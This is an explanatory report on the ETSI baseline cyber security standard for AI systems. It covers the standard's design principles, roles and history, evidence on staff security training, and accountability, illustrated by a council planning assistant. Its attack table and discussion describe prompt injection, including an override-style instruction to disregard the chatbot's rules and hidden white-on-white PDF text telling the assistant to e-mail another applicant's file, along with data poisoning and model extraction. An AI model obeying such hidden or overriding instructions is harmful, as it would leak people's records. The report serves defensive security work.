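# Security baseline principles for AI systems: secure design and human responsibility

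## What the standard is, whom it addresses and what it asks at the design stage

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is a European Standard that sets out what organisations must do to protect an AI system against attack, from the decision to build it until the deletion of the model and its data. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as standards organisations. It adopted the text on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Slovenia's edition, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), came out in January 2026. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre has since issued advice to public bodies, NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the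 Public Sector* (2026), that draws mainly on the standard.

ETSI's announcement (2026) lists vendors, integrators and operators among the intended readers. The standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. It covers AI systems meant for deployment, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build purely for research. It deals with attacks on AI systems and does not cover crimes that people commit with the help of AI, or biased or bad advice from a system that nobody has tampered with.

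### Why ordinary software security is not enough

*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber security agencies (NCSC and CISA) published in November 2023, distinguishes machine-learning software from conventional programs by its ability to find patterns in data "without the rules having to be explicitly programmed by a human". A reviewer therefore can't read a model's rules line by line, as they could with a conventional program. Because training data determines the model's behaviour, anyone who can tamper with the data can change what the system does without touching its code. The model's answers also carry traces of that data, so someone who can only ask it questions may still extract private facts. A language model also receives its operator's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them,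 so it can mistake text in a document for an instruction.

AI systems are also harder to test. NCSC-IE notes that conventional software follows predetermined logic, whereas AI systems are probabilistic and can produce unexpected results. Passing a test once is therefore weaker evidence that an AI system works correctly than it would be for conventional software.

AI systems still need ordinary security. A stolen password can give an attacker access to an AI system as easily as to any other, and NCSC-IE says that many of the measures it recommends are existing controls, applied consistently. But in May 2024 the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* reported that 47 per cent of organisations using AI had no AI-specific security practices or processes.

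### The planning assistant and the attacks on it

A companion document, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives example measures for every provision and applies them to a handful of scenarios. In one, an organisation builds a chatbot on a publicly available language model, which it reaches through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which one program calls another. One variant is a local council whose chatbot advises on and handles planning applications.

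An imagined council of this kind receives 4,000 planning applications a year (all figures in this example are invented). Its planning assistant reads the PDFs that applicants upload, looks up planning policies and case records, and recommends whether the council should accept each application or return it to the applicant. It can also send e-mail. Each ability is ordinary, but together they allow text written by a stranger to enter a system that can access other people's records and send them out.

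The table gives the attacks that matter for such a system.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example against the planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants malicious data in a training set to change how the model behaves | A property company seeds the web with false statements of planning law, and the model's provider trains on them |
| Evasion | Manipulates an input so that the model gets it wrong; the model itself stays as it was | An applicant retouches a scanned site plan so that the assistant misreads the boundary |
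| Model inversion | Infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs | The council has trained the model further on old case files, and a user coaxes out an objector's medical details |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | A user establishes that a named person's file was among those case files |
| Model extraction | Queries a model repeatedly and builds a copy from its answers | A rival supplier reproduces the council's adapted model |
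| Direct prompt injection | Enters a prompt that makes the model produce unintended or harmful output | An applicant tells the chatbot to disregard its rules and recommend acceptance |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document or web page that the system reads and may obey | White text on a white page of a PDF tells the assistant to e-mail another applicant's file |

The ETSI standard and the UK code it is based on both mention membership inference without defining it, so the table uses the meaning given in arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary by a software-architecture project. The standard's introduction also leaves "model obfuscation" undefined; the same summary explains it as hiding malicious functionality inside a model. The ETSI guide's entries for "model inversion" and "inference attack" are so similar that someone writing a threat model could classify most incidents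 as either.

The attacks the council faces depend on how it uses its data. If it only rents a model and lets it look up case records, nobody can recover those records by model inversion, because the model never trained on them. The council is still exposed to whatever went into the provider's training set. Indirect prompt injection requires only a document that the assistant will read, with no need for training data, and the council receives thousands of such documents every year.

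The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection only in its introduction. Provision 5.1.3-1, on threat modelling, gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as its examples. An assessor who worked through only the numbered provisions could therefore miss the attack to which the planning assistant is most exposed. The ETSI guide, however, lists prompt injection among common threats.

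### Thirteen principles, and how binding they are

The standard divides the life of an AI system into five phases and hangs thirteen principles on them:

- Secure design: (1) raise awareness of AI security threats and risks; (2) design the system for security as well as functionality and performance; (3) evaluate the threats and manage the risks; (4) enable human responsibility.
- Secure development: (5) identify, track and protect assets; (6) secure the infrastructure; (7) secure the supply chain; (8) document data, models and prompts; (9) test and evaluate.
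- Secure deployment: (10) communicate with the people who use the system or whom it affects, and set up processes for them.
- Secure maintenance: (11) keep up security updates, patches and mitigations; (12) monitor the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life: (13) dispose of data and models properly.

Principle 1 calls on organisations to include AI threats in their security training, tailor that training to each job and keep all staff aware of new threats. Principle 2 covers the work from the decision to build through to the finished design. It calls on organisations to document their assessment of need and risk, design the system to withstand attack and failure, create an audit trail, check outside components and providers, and give the system only the permissions it needs. Under Principle 3, organisations analyse threats, review that analysis whenever a setting changes, apply controls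 that match their risk tolerance, and warn others about threats they cannot remove. Principle 4 is about whether people can oversee the system, judge its outputs and step in where the organisation relies on them to do so.

Each principle is divided into numbered provisions, and the verb in each provision shows how binding it is. ETSI's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and they ban "must" except in direct quotation. Anyone claiming conformity has to meet every "shall" provision that applies to them (a separate ETSI specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess this). According to the ETSI guide, organisations are also expected to follow recommendations unless they are inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model in use.

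Of the 26 provisions in the design phase, 18 contain a "shall".

| Principle | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Recommended only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | 5 | 4 | Using several channels for threat updates (5.1.1-2.1) |
| 2. Secure design | 9 | 8 | Encouraging staff to report risks (5.1.2-5.1) |
| 3. Threats and risks | 7 | 5 | Assurance from outside parties responsible for a risk (5.1.3-3); continuous monitoring and review (5.1.3-4) |
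| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | Capability for oversight (5.1.4-1); outputs that people can assess (5.1.4-2); checking that the specified data controls exist (5.1.4-4); telling users about prohibited uses (5.1.4-5) |

That 69 per cent is close to the share for the whole standard, where 49 of 72 provisions contain a "shall". Principle 4 has the lowest share of requirements of all thirteen principles.

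The count slightly overstates what is compulsory, because three of the 18 provisions combine requirements with recommendations. Provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence on an external provider but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires threat analysis but recommends reviewing it regularly and covering AI-specific attacks. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers and System Operators to pass on threats that Developers cannot resolve, but only recommends describing the risks, impacts and remedies in detail.

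Provision 5.1.4-3, the only mandatory provision in Principle 4, applies "where human oversight is a risk control". In that case, the organisation must design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. A council could therefore comply with the provision while using a planning assistant that no person ever checks, as long as the council's risk assessment did not list human review as a control.

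### Who has to do it

The provisions fall on roles, and a role depends on what an organisation does with an AI system, not on what line of business it is in. The ETSI standard defines five:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. Individuals count as well as companies, and open-source models as well as proprietary ones.
- System Operators deploy an AI system in their own infrastructure or maintain it there. A contractor that deploys a system for a client is also a System Operator.
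- Data Custodians control permissions for the data that a system uses, and the integrity of that data. Those who set the policies for its use belong here too, and one system can have several Data Custodians.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected Entities are people and technologies, such as apps, that the system touches without necessarily interacting with them.

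One organisation can hold several roles. The council is both Developer and System Operator of its planning assistant, which it builds around another company's model, and Data Custodian for its own case records. The company that trained the model is also a Developer. Planning officers and applicants who use the chatbot are End-users. Principle 1 applies primarily to Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians. The other three design principles apply primarily to Developers and System Operators, although a few provisions under Principle 2 also involve Data Custodians. The roles do not correspond exactly to those in the EU's AI Act, because a System Operator that changes a system can count as a "provider" under the Act, not just a "deployer".

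The definition of Affected Entities is badly worded. It covers those who are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it excludes an applicant who posts a paper form and has it returned on the assistant's recommendation, because that decision affects her directly. She is not an End-user either, because she has never used the chatbot. ETSI presumably meant to include her. The error matters little at the design stage, where none of the provisions mentions Affected Entities.

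### Where the text came from, and when human responsibility entered

The standard is the fifth in a line of texts that began two years earlier. The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA describe good practice in four phases, without numbered requirements. Their design section has headings on raising staff awareness, modelling threats, designing for security as well as functionality and performance, and choosing a model. The UK government turned the first three into principles for a draft code of practice, published for comment on 15 May 2024, and kept the advice on choosing a model as an explanatory note.

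After the consultation, the UK government revised the draft and issued it on 31 January 2025 as a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). Alongside it, the government published the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the IT company Kainos wrote on commission and which ETSI drew on for its own guide. ETSI published the provisions in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, under the standard's current title, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European Standard followed in December.

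The wording of the design provisions barely changed in these last steps, but the status of the works they cite did. TS 104 223 lists 21 outside publications, including the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as necessary for its application. In the ETSI standard, the same works are background reading, and conformity does not depend on them.

The large changes came earlier, between the May 2024 draft and the January 2025 UK Code. The draft's first four principles contained 31 provisions, 20 of which used "shall".

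Principle 1 was originally "Raise staff awareness of threats and risks". The draft required a review of training content at least every six months. The final text requires one "regularly", which can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, according to the ETSI guide. The final text also requires all staff to stay aware of new threats, whereas the draft only recommended updates for Developers' staff.

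Principle 2 kept its title but now addresses Developers as well as System Operators. It also gained provision 5.1.2-2, which requires a system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failure. The draft had no equivalent under this principle, which is surprising given its title.

Principle 3 was "Model the threats to your system", and the new title adds the management of risks. Applying controls to the risks that the analysis finds went from a recommendation to a requirement. Two items dropped out: a compulsory list of attackers' motives and routes, which moved to the implementation guide, and a recommendation to carry out data protection impact assessments. (Anyone tracing the change should know that the government's own account attaches the upgrade to provision 3.4. In the published Code, 3.4 still reads "should", and the stronger verb is in 3.1.3.)

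Principle 4 was largely rewritten. In the draft it was titled "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks", a phrase from a single bullet point in the 2023 guidelines. Its six provisions, three of them compulsory ("shall"), covered safeguards around model outputs, limits on access through APIs and warnings to users. Human oversight appeared only in a note, as something those safeguards could include. The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) explains that some respondents had misunderstood the focus of the principle and that others thought it too burdensome. The government therefore renamed it "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", added provisions on oversight and on outputs that people can assess, moved the API controls to Principle 6, and removed the compulsory output safeguards from the principle.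 The explanation includes no evidence that human oversight makes an AI system more secure, so that claim needs to be tested separately.

The consultation drew 123 responses, 68 per cent of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80 per cent backed the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and 11 per cent opposed it. Support for including each principle ranged from 83 to 90 per cent, with 90 for Principle 1, 85 for Principle 2, and 84 each for Principles 3 and 4. Only 45 per cent thought the draft was detailed enough, while 32 per cent did not and the rest did not know. The UK government nonetheless describes this as a majority in favour. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question about effects, 62 per cent expected financial or other effects from meeting the requirements, but very few supplied figures, so the consultation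 provides almost no evidence of what conformity costs.

These numbers are weaker evidence of support for the final text than they appear. People who answer a government consultation are not a random sample, and "do you support the inclusion of" is an easy question to answer yes to. More importantly, respondents were judging the draft. The introduction to the UK Code reports support of 83 to 90 per cent for "each principle in the Code", but the government added Principle 13 after the consultation, and the draft Principle 4 that 84 per cent endorsed was about user interactions.

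## Training staff in threats specific to AI

An organisation can treat the five provisions of Principle 1 as a procedure:

1. Add AI security content to the existing cyber security training, and regularly review and update it (5.1.1-1).
2. Tailor the AI training to each person's role (5.1.1-1.1).
3. Require all staff to keep up with the latest AI threats and, where remedies exist, with those too (5.1.1-2).
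4. Spread the updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters (5.1.1-2.1, a recommendation).
5. Train developers in secure coding and system design for AI (5.1.1-2.2).

Provision 5.1.2-5.1 is listed under Principle 2 but belongs with the training provisions. It recommends encouraging employees to look for and report security risks in AI systems, which they can only do once they know what a risk looks like.

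The usual advice is to build on existing training. ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, also recommends treating AI security as an addition to current practice. According to the ETSI guide, the added content should cover basic AI concepts, threats and regulations, how to watch for threats and whom to tell. For a chatbot, the guide adds personal data, leaks of confidential information, false statements by the model ("hallucinations") and overreliance on its answers. Much of the material is free, including the security project OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists common weaknesses in systems built on language models.

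The guide quotes an older wording of 5.1.1-1, which requires organisations to update the training content "where necessary". The ETSI standard omits those two words, so read literally, it requires regular updates even when nothing has changed. An assessor would probably still accept a dated record of a review that found nothing to change.

The ETSI guide makes "regularly" depend on the risk, so each organisation has to choose its own intervals. A council whose planning assistant reads strangers' documents and can send e-mail might have one named person check the news feeds weekly, review the course every quarter and update it as soon as the assistant gains a new ability. The council should record the intervals and the reasons for them, because the standard sets no fixed interval for an assessor to check against.

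Small organisations can do all this more cheaply. Under the guide, they can keep a log of significant developments, such as a new edition of the OWASP list, and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. Coding standards that point to published guidelines, together with code reviews and mentoring, can replace a developers' course. The obligations stay the same, so even a two-person firm needs evidence that it meets them, but a dated log would probably be enough.

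For reporting, the guide suggests a template for chatbot incidents, a dedicated messaging channel and recognition for people who raise problems. Its fraud-detection scenario adds anonymous reporting and follow-up on what the organisation did about each concern. Both would suit a council, where a junior caseworker may hesitate to criticise a system that senior managers bought.

### A syllabus for the planning assistant

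The guide's advice on training by role covers engineers, chief information security officers, risk officers and IT operations, but not the people who use the chatbot all day. The caseworker's row below is therefore adapted from the guide's general course. The last column is a suggestion for this example.

| Role | What to teach | What the person should then be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | How the assistant reads uploads; that a PDF can contain text no person can see; hallucinations and overreliance; which personal data to keep out of the chat | Stop and report when the assistant drafts an unexpected e-mail or brings in another applicant's record |
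| Developer | Secure coding for AI, including checks on inputs; threat modelling; red teaming (attacking one's own system to find weaknesses) | Plant an instruction in a test PDF, trace what the assistant does with it and change the design |
| Risk officer | The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute; threat modelling; ways to reduce risks | Send back a threat model that leaves out indirect prompt injection |
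| IT operations | Installing security controls in the live system and maintaining them | Cut off the assistant's access to e-mail and case records quickly, and preserve the logs |

The chief information security officer needs governance, incident response and regulation.

Developers also need training in using the AI assistants that now write much of their code, a topic missing from the guide's entry on secure coding. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with 15 professional software engineers and observations of them working on security-related tasks. The assistants produced plausible code with security gaps unless the engineers explicitly asked for security. Past research cited in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found vulnerabilities in around 40 per cent of AI-generated code, although newer models may do better. The council's developers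 should therefore practise stating security requirements in their instructions and checking the code for what is missing. The study of 15 engineers is enough to show that the problem exists, but it did not test whether a course would fix it.

### How many organisations train their staff

Provision 5.1.1-1 relies on an organisation already having a training programme to which it can add AI content. Most British businesses don't have one. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's technology ministry ran with the Home Office, 19 per cent of businesses reported security training or awareness-raising for staff, the same as a year earlier. The figure was 84 per cent for large businesses and 17 per cent for charities.

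The survey also found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had a practice or process for managing its security risks, which is about 7 per cent of all businesses. Training staff in AI threats and assessing AI tools before use would each count as such a practice, so at most roughly 24 per cent did either. The result is hard to compare with the government's 2024 figure for organisations using AI, because the newer question included businesses that were only considering it. The survey did not cover councils.

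### Whether security training works

No field trial appears to have tested whether the training in Principle 1 reduces successful attacks on AI systems. The best related evidence concerns phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the strongest study, a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided its 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them a simulated phishing e-mail in each of eight months in 2023. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about the e-mail that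 had just fooled them.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of e-mail mattered far more, as 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once.

Employees also had to take a general security course every year. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern as a course with none. But earlier studies found that gains on security quizzes disappear within months, which makes a permanent benefit unlikely.

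One reason for the small effect is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later, while each additional static page completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds. Neither figure proves that the format made the difference, because people who finish a lesson may differ from those who close it, but the results give no reason to recommend static pages of tips.

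Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, also reached a negative conclusion in a large-scale reproduction based on the NIST Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing e-mail is to detect. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reported better results from a 12-month study in which more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies received 31 kinds of phishing e-mail. The e-mails' success rate nearly halved within six months, and employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat the mistake. But a fall over time is hard to interpret unless an untrained group receives the same e-mails, because the click rate also depends on the e-mail used. At UC San Diego Health, switching from one e-mail to another could change the click rate more than tenfold, so the randomised result deserves more weight.

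Training may do more to increase reporting than to reduce clicking. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 staff at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5 per cent of the e-mails and reported 5.6 per cent. Those who clicked saw a training page, and were then between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time, after allowing for stable differences between individuals. Pages that explicitly urged staff to report suspicious messages largely removed this effect, while pages that annotated the warning signs in the e-mail made it slightly worse. Each campaign had its own e-mail and its own page, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Even so, the study gives some support to encouraging staff to report, as provision 5.1.2-5.1 recommends.

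Studies of AI-specific training provide much weaker evidence. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, randomly assigned 151 American adults to a three-minute lesson on either AI-enabled manipulation or ordinary topics such as passwords and backups. The AI group then scored 65.3 per cent on a test about AI threats, compared with 57.4 per cent for the other group. A gap was to be expected, because the test immediately followed the lesson and covered what only the AI group had just learned. On the questions about recognising threats, the difference was not statistically significant.

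In *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026), people given customised training averaged 93 on a quiz, compared with 85 for those who took a commercial course and 82 for those with no training, but the customised group had only 18 members. *TrainShield* (2026) tested a tool that delivers short lessons when a risky event occurs. It also relied on 18 testers, who rated the tool's usefulness themselves. None of the three studies measured what people did at work months later. They also deal with scams and general security, whereas the ETSI standard is about attacks on AI systems.

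### What carries over to AI threats

The finding about attention probably also applies to training on AI threats. A caseworker with forty applications to process has no more reason to study a page on prompt injection than a nurse has to study one on phishing. Short interactive exercises using the council's own assistant are likely to work better than an annual slideshow, though the evidence for them is modest.

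The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the attacks work differently. A phishing e-mail has to fool a person, who at least gets to see it. White text on a white page has to fool only the model, and no amount of vigilance will let a caseworker read it. What she can notice is the result, such as a draft e-mail with a stranger's file attached. Her training should therefore concentrate on symptoms and on reporting them. (Judging whether the assistant's recommendations are right is a different skill, and reviewers' tendency to accept AI output makes it harder.)

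Staff still make some choices themselves, such as whether to paste a case file into an unapproved chatbot. The phishing results apply more closely to these choices, and they suggest that with training alone, many people will still choose wrongly.

Training developers could be much more valuable than phishing training. One developer who learns not to give the assistant unrestricted e-mail access protects every applicant, whereas phishing training has to work on thousands of people separately. This argument is based on how the systems work, and the phishing trials are not evidence for or against it. If the council can afford only one good course, it should probably train the developers and give everyone else a short exercise.

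### How to tell when training has changed nothing

Provision 5.1.1-2 obliges an organisation to "require" awareness, but Principle 1 does not oblige it to check whether staff have that awareness. An organisation can therefore satisfy the wording by running a course and recording that everyone attended. The ETSI standard also states that using several channels "will ensure broad dissemination and understanding", but messages that people close within seconds are unlikely to ensure understanding.

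Suppose that all 40 of the council's caseworkers complete the course and pass the quiz. They reported three oddities in the assistant's behaviour in the year before the course and report three more in the year after. Nobody can tell from the register alone whether there were no other oddities, whether there were plenty that staff didn't recognise, or whether staff recognised them but didn't know whom to tell.

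To find out whether the course works, the council has to stage incidents itself, so that it knows how many there were. It could train 20 caseworkers in spring and 20 in autumn, and over the summer show each of them two staged incidents on a test copy of the system, such as a draft e-mail with the wrong applicant's file attached. If the trained group reports 5 of its 40 incidents and the untrained group reports 4, the course has made little difference, but if the trained group reports 25, the course has almost certainly worked.

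A test this small can only detect large effects. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting a five-point difference in click rates. Missing small effects matters little to a council, since a course that raises reporting by two points isn't worth much.

Several other measures would help:

- **Refusals:** how many staff decline a staged request to do something unsafe, such as uploading a case file to an outside chatbot.
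- **Speed:** how long it takes for a report to reach someone who can switch off the assistant's access.
- **Developers' work:** how often code reviewers find missing input checks or excessive permissions, before and after the course.
- **Replies:** what share of reports get an answer saying what the council did. People who hear nothing may well stop reporting.

After good training, the council should expect more reports outside the staged exercises, including false alarms, and should not treat the increase as a sign that the assistant has become less safe. If staff still don't report staged incidents, the council should change the exercise or make reporting easier before repeating the course.

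## Deciding whether to build the system and who answers for it

Provision 5.1.2-1 requires the System Operator, the Developer or both to carry out a "thorough assessment" as part of deciding whether to create an AI system. They document the business need or problem, the system's AI security risks, and their strategies for reducing them.

The timing is the easiest part to check. If the council dates its assessment after signing the contract, the assessment can't have been part of the decision. The ETSI standard is less specific about the rest. It does not define "thorough", require a comparison with other ways of meeting the need, or specify what result should stop a project. The phrase "System Operator and/or Developer" allows either organisation to do the work, so each may assume that the other has done it.

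The ETSI guide is more concrete and recommends first checking the proposed system against the business need, using the software-quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 as a model. The next step is to assess how sensitive the data is, how much of it there is, how the system connects to others and how complex the model is. For a chatbot, the assessment should focus on internal data, abuse, and the legal and reputational damage from misleading answers. Larger organisations should also have criteria for sending high-impact proposals to a full assessment by security, legal, compliance and business staff. A small team can describe its method on a wiki page.

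### Choices the assessment should force

An assessment is worth the effort only if it can change the design. The guide's cases show where it might.

The first choice is between a language model and something simpler. If a chatbot only has to summarise text or sort messages by sentiment, the guide suggests considering an algorithm built for that task. The security argument for this is strong, because a sentiment classifier can output only a few labels, so the worst an attacker can do with a crafted message is get it mislabelled. A language model with access to e-mail may follow instructions in such a message.

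In the fraud-detection scenario, the choice is between a gradient-boosting model and a deep neural network. A gradient-boosting model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The guide recommends gradient boosting where people need to understand how the system reached a decision. But the model is only relatively explainable, since nobody can take in hundreds of trees at once. The guide's fraud example later adds SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result.

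An organisation that wants a specialised language model can fine-tune a supplier's model (train it further on the organisation's own data) or train one from scratch. Fine-tuning is faster and simpler, but it can mean handing sensitive data to the supplier. Training from scratch gives more control, but the organisation must protect all the training data itself, for example with encrypted storage and access management.

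The guide's comparison leaves out two options. An organisation can fine-tune a downloadable model on its own machines, much as the company in the fraud scenario does, and keep the data in-house. Or it can avoid training and have a rented model look up records as needed. Extracts from those records then go to the provider with each question, so the contract should forbid the provider to train on them.

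The council should first ask whether it needs the planning assistant. Suppose 1,200 of its 4,000 applications arrive incomplete each year, and 900 of those lack a fee, a signature or a compulsory document. An online form that can't be submitted without these items would catch the 900, and instructions hidden in white text in a PDF couldn't influence it. The other 300 have faults that someone can find only by reading the documents, such as a site plan that doesn't match the description.

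The case for a language model therefore rests on those 300 applications and on answering applicants' questions, not on all 4,000 applications. The council may still decide to build the assistant, but its assessment should weigh this smaller benefit against the risk that a hidden instruction causes the assistant to send out somebody's file.

The written record can be short. It should cover the need, with figures; the options the council rejected and why; the attacks the chosen design makes possible; and what the council will do about each. It should also name the person who made the decision, although the provision does not require this.

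### The Data Custodian's part

Three provisions give the Data Custodian a part in the design. At the council, this would probably be the records manager.

Under provision 5.1.2-1.1, the Data Custodian must take part in internal discussions of the system's requirements and data needs. The guide suggests workshops with developers and security staff, and a data-governance checklist for design meetings. The requirement applies only if the Data Custodian belongs to the Developer's organisation. If the council bought a finished assistant instead of building one, the Developer would be another company, and the provision would not oblige that company to consult the council's records manager. The council would have to require that consultation in the contract.

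Provision 5.1.2-5 requires Data Custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits both the sensitivity of the data it "was trained on" and the controls meant to protect that data. If the council wants to fine-tune a model on old case files, some of which contain objectors' medical details, the records manager might accept this for an internal tool used only by caseworkers who can already open those files. She should refuse it for a public chatbot, because a stranger could get the chatbot to reveal the details.

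This provision's wording covers training data but not data that the system looks up. If the council rents a model and connects it to the case records, the provision, read literally, doesn't apply to those records, even though they are the most sensitive data in the system. The records manager should assess them anyway.

She also can't judge data she knows nothing about. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests for information in August 2026 to more than 30 AI companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. A council using a model from one of these companies would have little basis to judge the data. Even a published summary is unlikely to show whether the training data included, say, leaked planning files. The assessment should then list this as "unknown", along with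 what the council will do about it.

Provision 5.1.4-4 recommends that Developers verify that the system has the security controls specified by the Data Custodian. None of the three provisions expressly requires or recommends that the Data Custodian specify any. The council should therefore ask the records manager for a written list, with each control written so that someone can test it. For example, "Delete uploaded PDFs after 90 days" is a better entry than "Handle personal data appropriately", which is too vague to test. A tester can check the deletion rule by uploading a marked file, waiting 90 days, and searching for it in the live system, the logs and the backups.

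The provision also leaves Developers to check their own work. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), guidance based on NIST's framework, recommends separate management for development and testing so that testers can independently correct the developers' course. For the council, a tester who doesn't report to the lead developer would be enough.

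### Who does what for the planning assistant

The ETSI standard assigns duties to organisations, but people must carry them out. The same NIST-based guidance recommends defining responsibilities for specific positions, from the board to procurement. Suppose the council designs the planning assistant and hires a software supplier to write and host the program that connects the rented model to the case records. The table shows one possible allocation, with the post accountable for each task in bold.

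| Task | Council | Supplier | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to build the assistant (5.1.2-1) | **Head of planning** decides; chief information security officer assesses the risks | Engineering lead explains the design and its known weaknesses | Product security lead supplies documentation |
| Settle which data it needs (5.1.2-1.1) | **Records manager** agrees a list with the lead developer | Engineering lead advises on what the software can do without | No part |
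| Judge whether the use suits the data (5.1.2-5) | **Records manager**, for the council's data | No part | **Training-data lead**, for the provider's data |
| Build the data controls | Records manager specifies them | **Engineering lead** | Product security lead sets up the controls on the provider's side |
| Verify the data controls (5.1.4-4) | **Test lead** | Engineering lead gives access to logs and backups | Product security lead confirms what the provider retains |
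| Review a change of model | No post | Account manager receives the notice | Product manager sends the notice |

Nobody answers for the last task, even though each organisation has done its own job. The provider replaces the model with a newer version and tells the supplier, its customer. The supplier's account manager sees that the software still works and files the message. The council's assessment now describes a model that is no longer running, and the new one may be easier to manipulate with text hidden in a PDF.

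Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) also warns that a vendor may substitute a model, widen its access to customer information or switch on features that nobody considered in the original review, and that existing contracts may not give the customer adequate notice. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling to cover new and updated settings, but no provision in the design phase requires the provider to announce a change of model. The council could require the supplier to forward every change notice within, say, two working days. It could then make the chief information security officer answerable for deciding whether to repeat the assessment, and keep the notice and the decision on file.

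Organisations that leave such gaps open can't count on the law to close them after an incident. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with an MEP the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

### Principle 4 names no accountable person

Principle 4 is titled "Enable human responsibility for AI systems", but it deals only with oversight, verification and information to users. None of its provisions requires an organisation to name a person who answers for the system. Provision 5.1.4-2 refers to outputs that people "are responsible for", which presupposes that somebody has already assigned the responsibility.

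Elsewhere, the ETSI standard says only that senior leaders "also have responsibilities to help protect their staff and infrastructure". The guide recommends interfaces that help human operators "understand their accountability", but this applies to the people who check outputs, not those who chose the system. The standard defines no role for "decision-makers and risk owners", although the 2023 guidelines it derives from were addressed partly to them (copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2023).

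ETSI could have required every organisation to name someone, though it couldn't sensibly have prescribed a chief risk officer in a standard that also applies to two-person firms. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks boards to "agree senior ownership of cyber security risks" and leaves the choice of person to them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes much further. Its Commitment 8, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for "systemic risk" (large-scale harm from the most advanced models) into four parts. The last column of the table adapts these parts to the council.

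| Responsibility | Who holds it under the code | Possible equivalent at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Councillors on the audit committee |
| Ownership: managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activity that creates the risk, such as the head of research or product | Head of planning |
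| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run that activity, such as a chief risk officer | Chief information security officer |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Head of internal audit |

A company that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to comply with Measure 8.1, the part of Commitment 8 on defining responsibilities. The arrangement's most useful feature is that it separates ownership from monitoring. The head of planning wants the assistant to go live and will benefit if it clears the backlog, so someone else should assess its risks. Under Measure 8.2, people with these responsibilities also need appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture, which a company might demonstrate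 with anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns.

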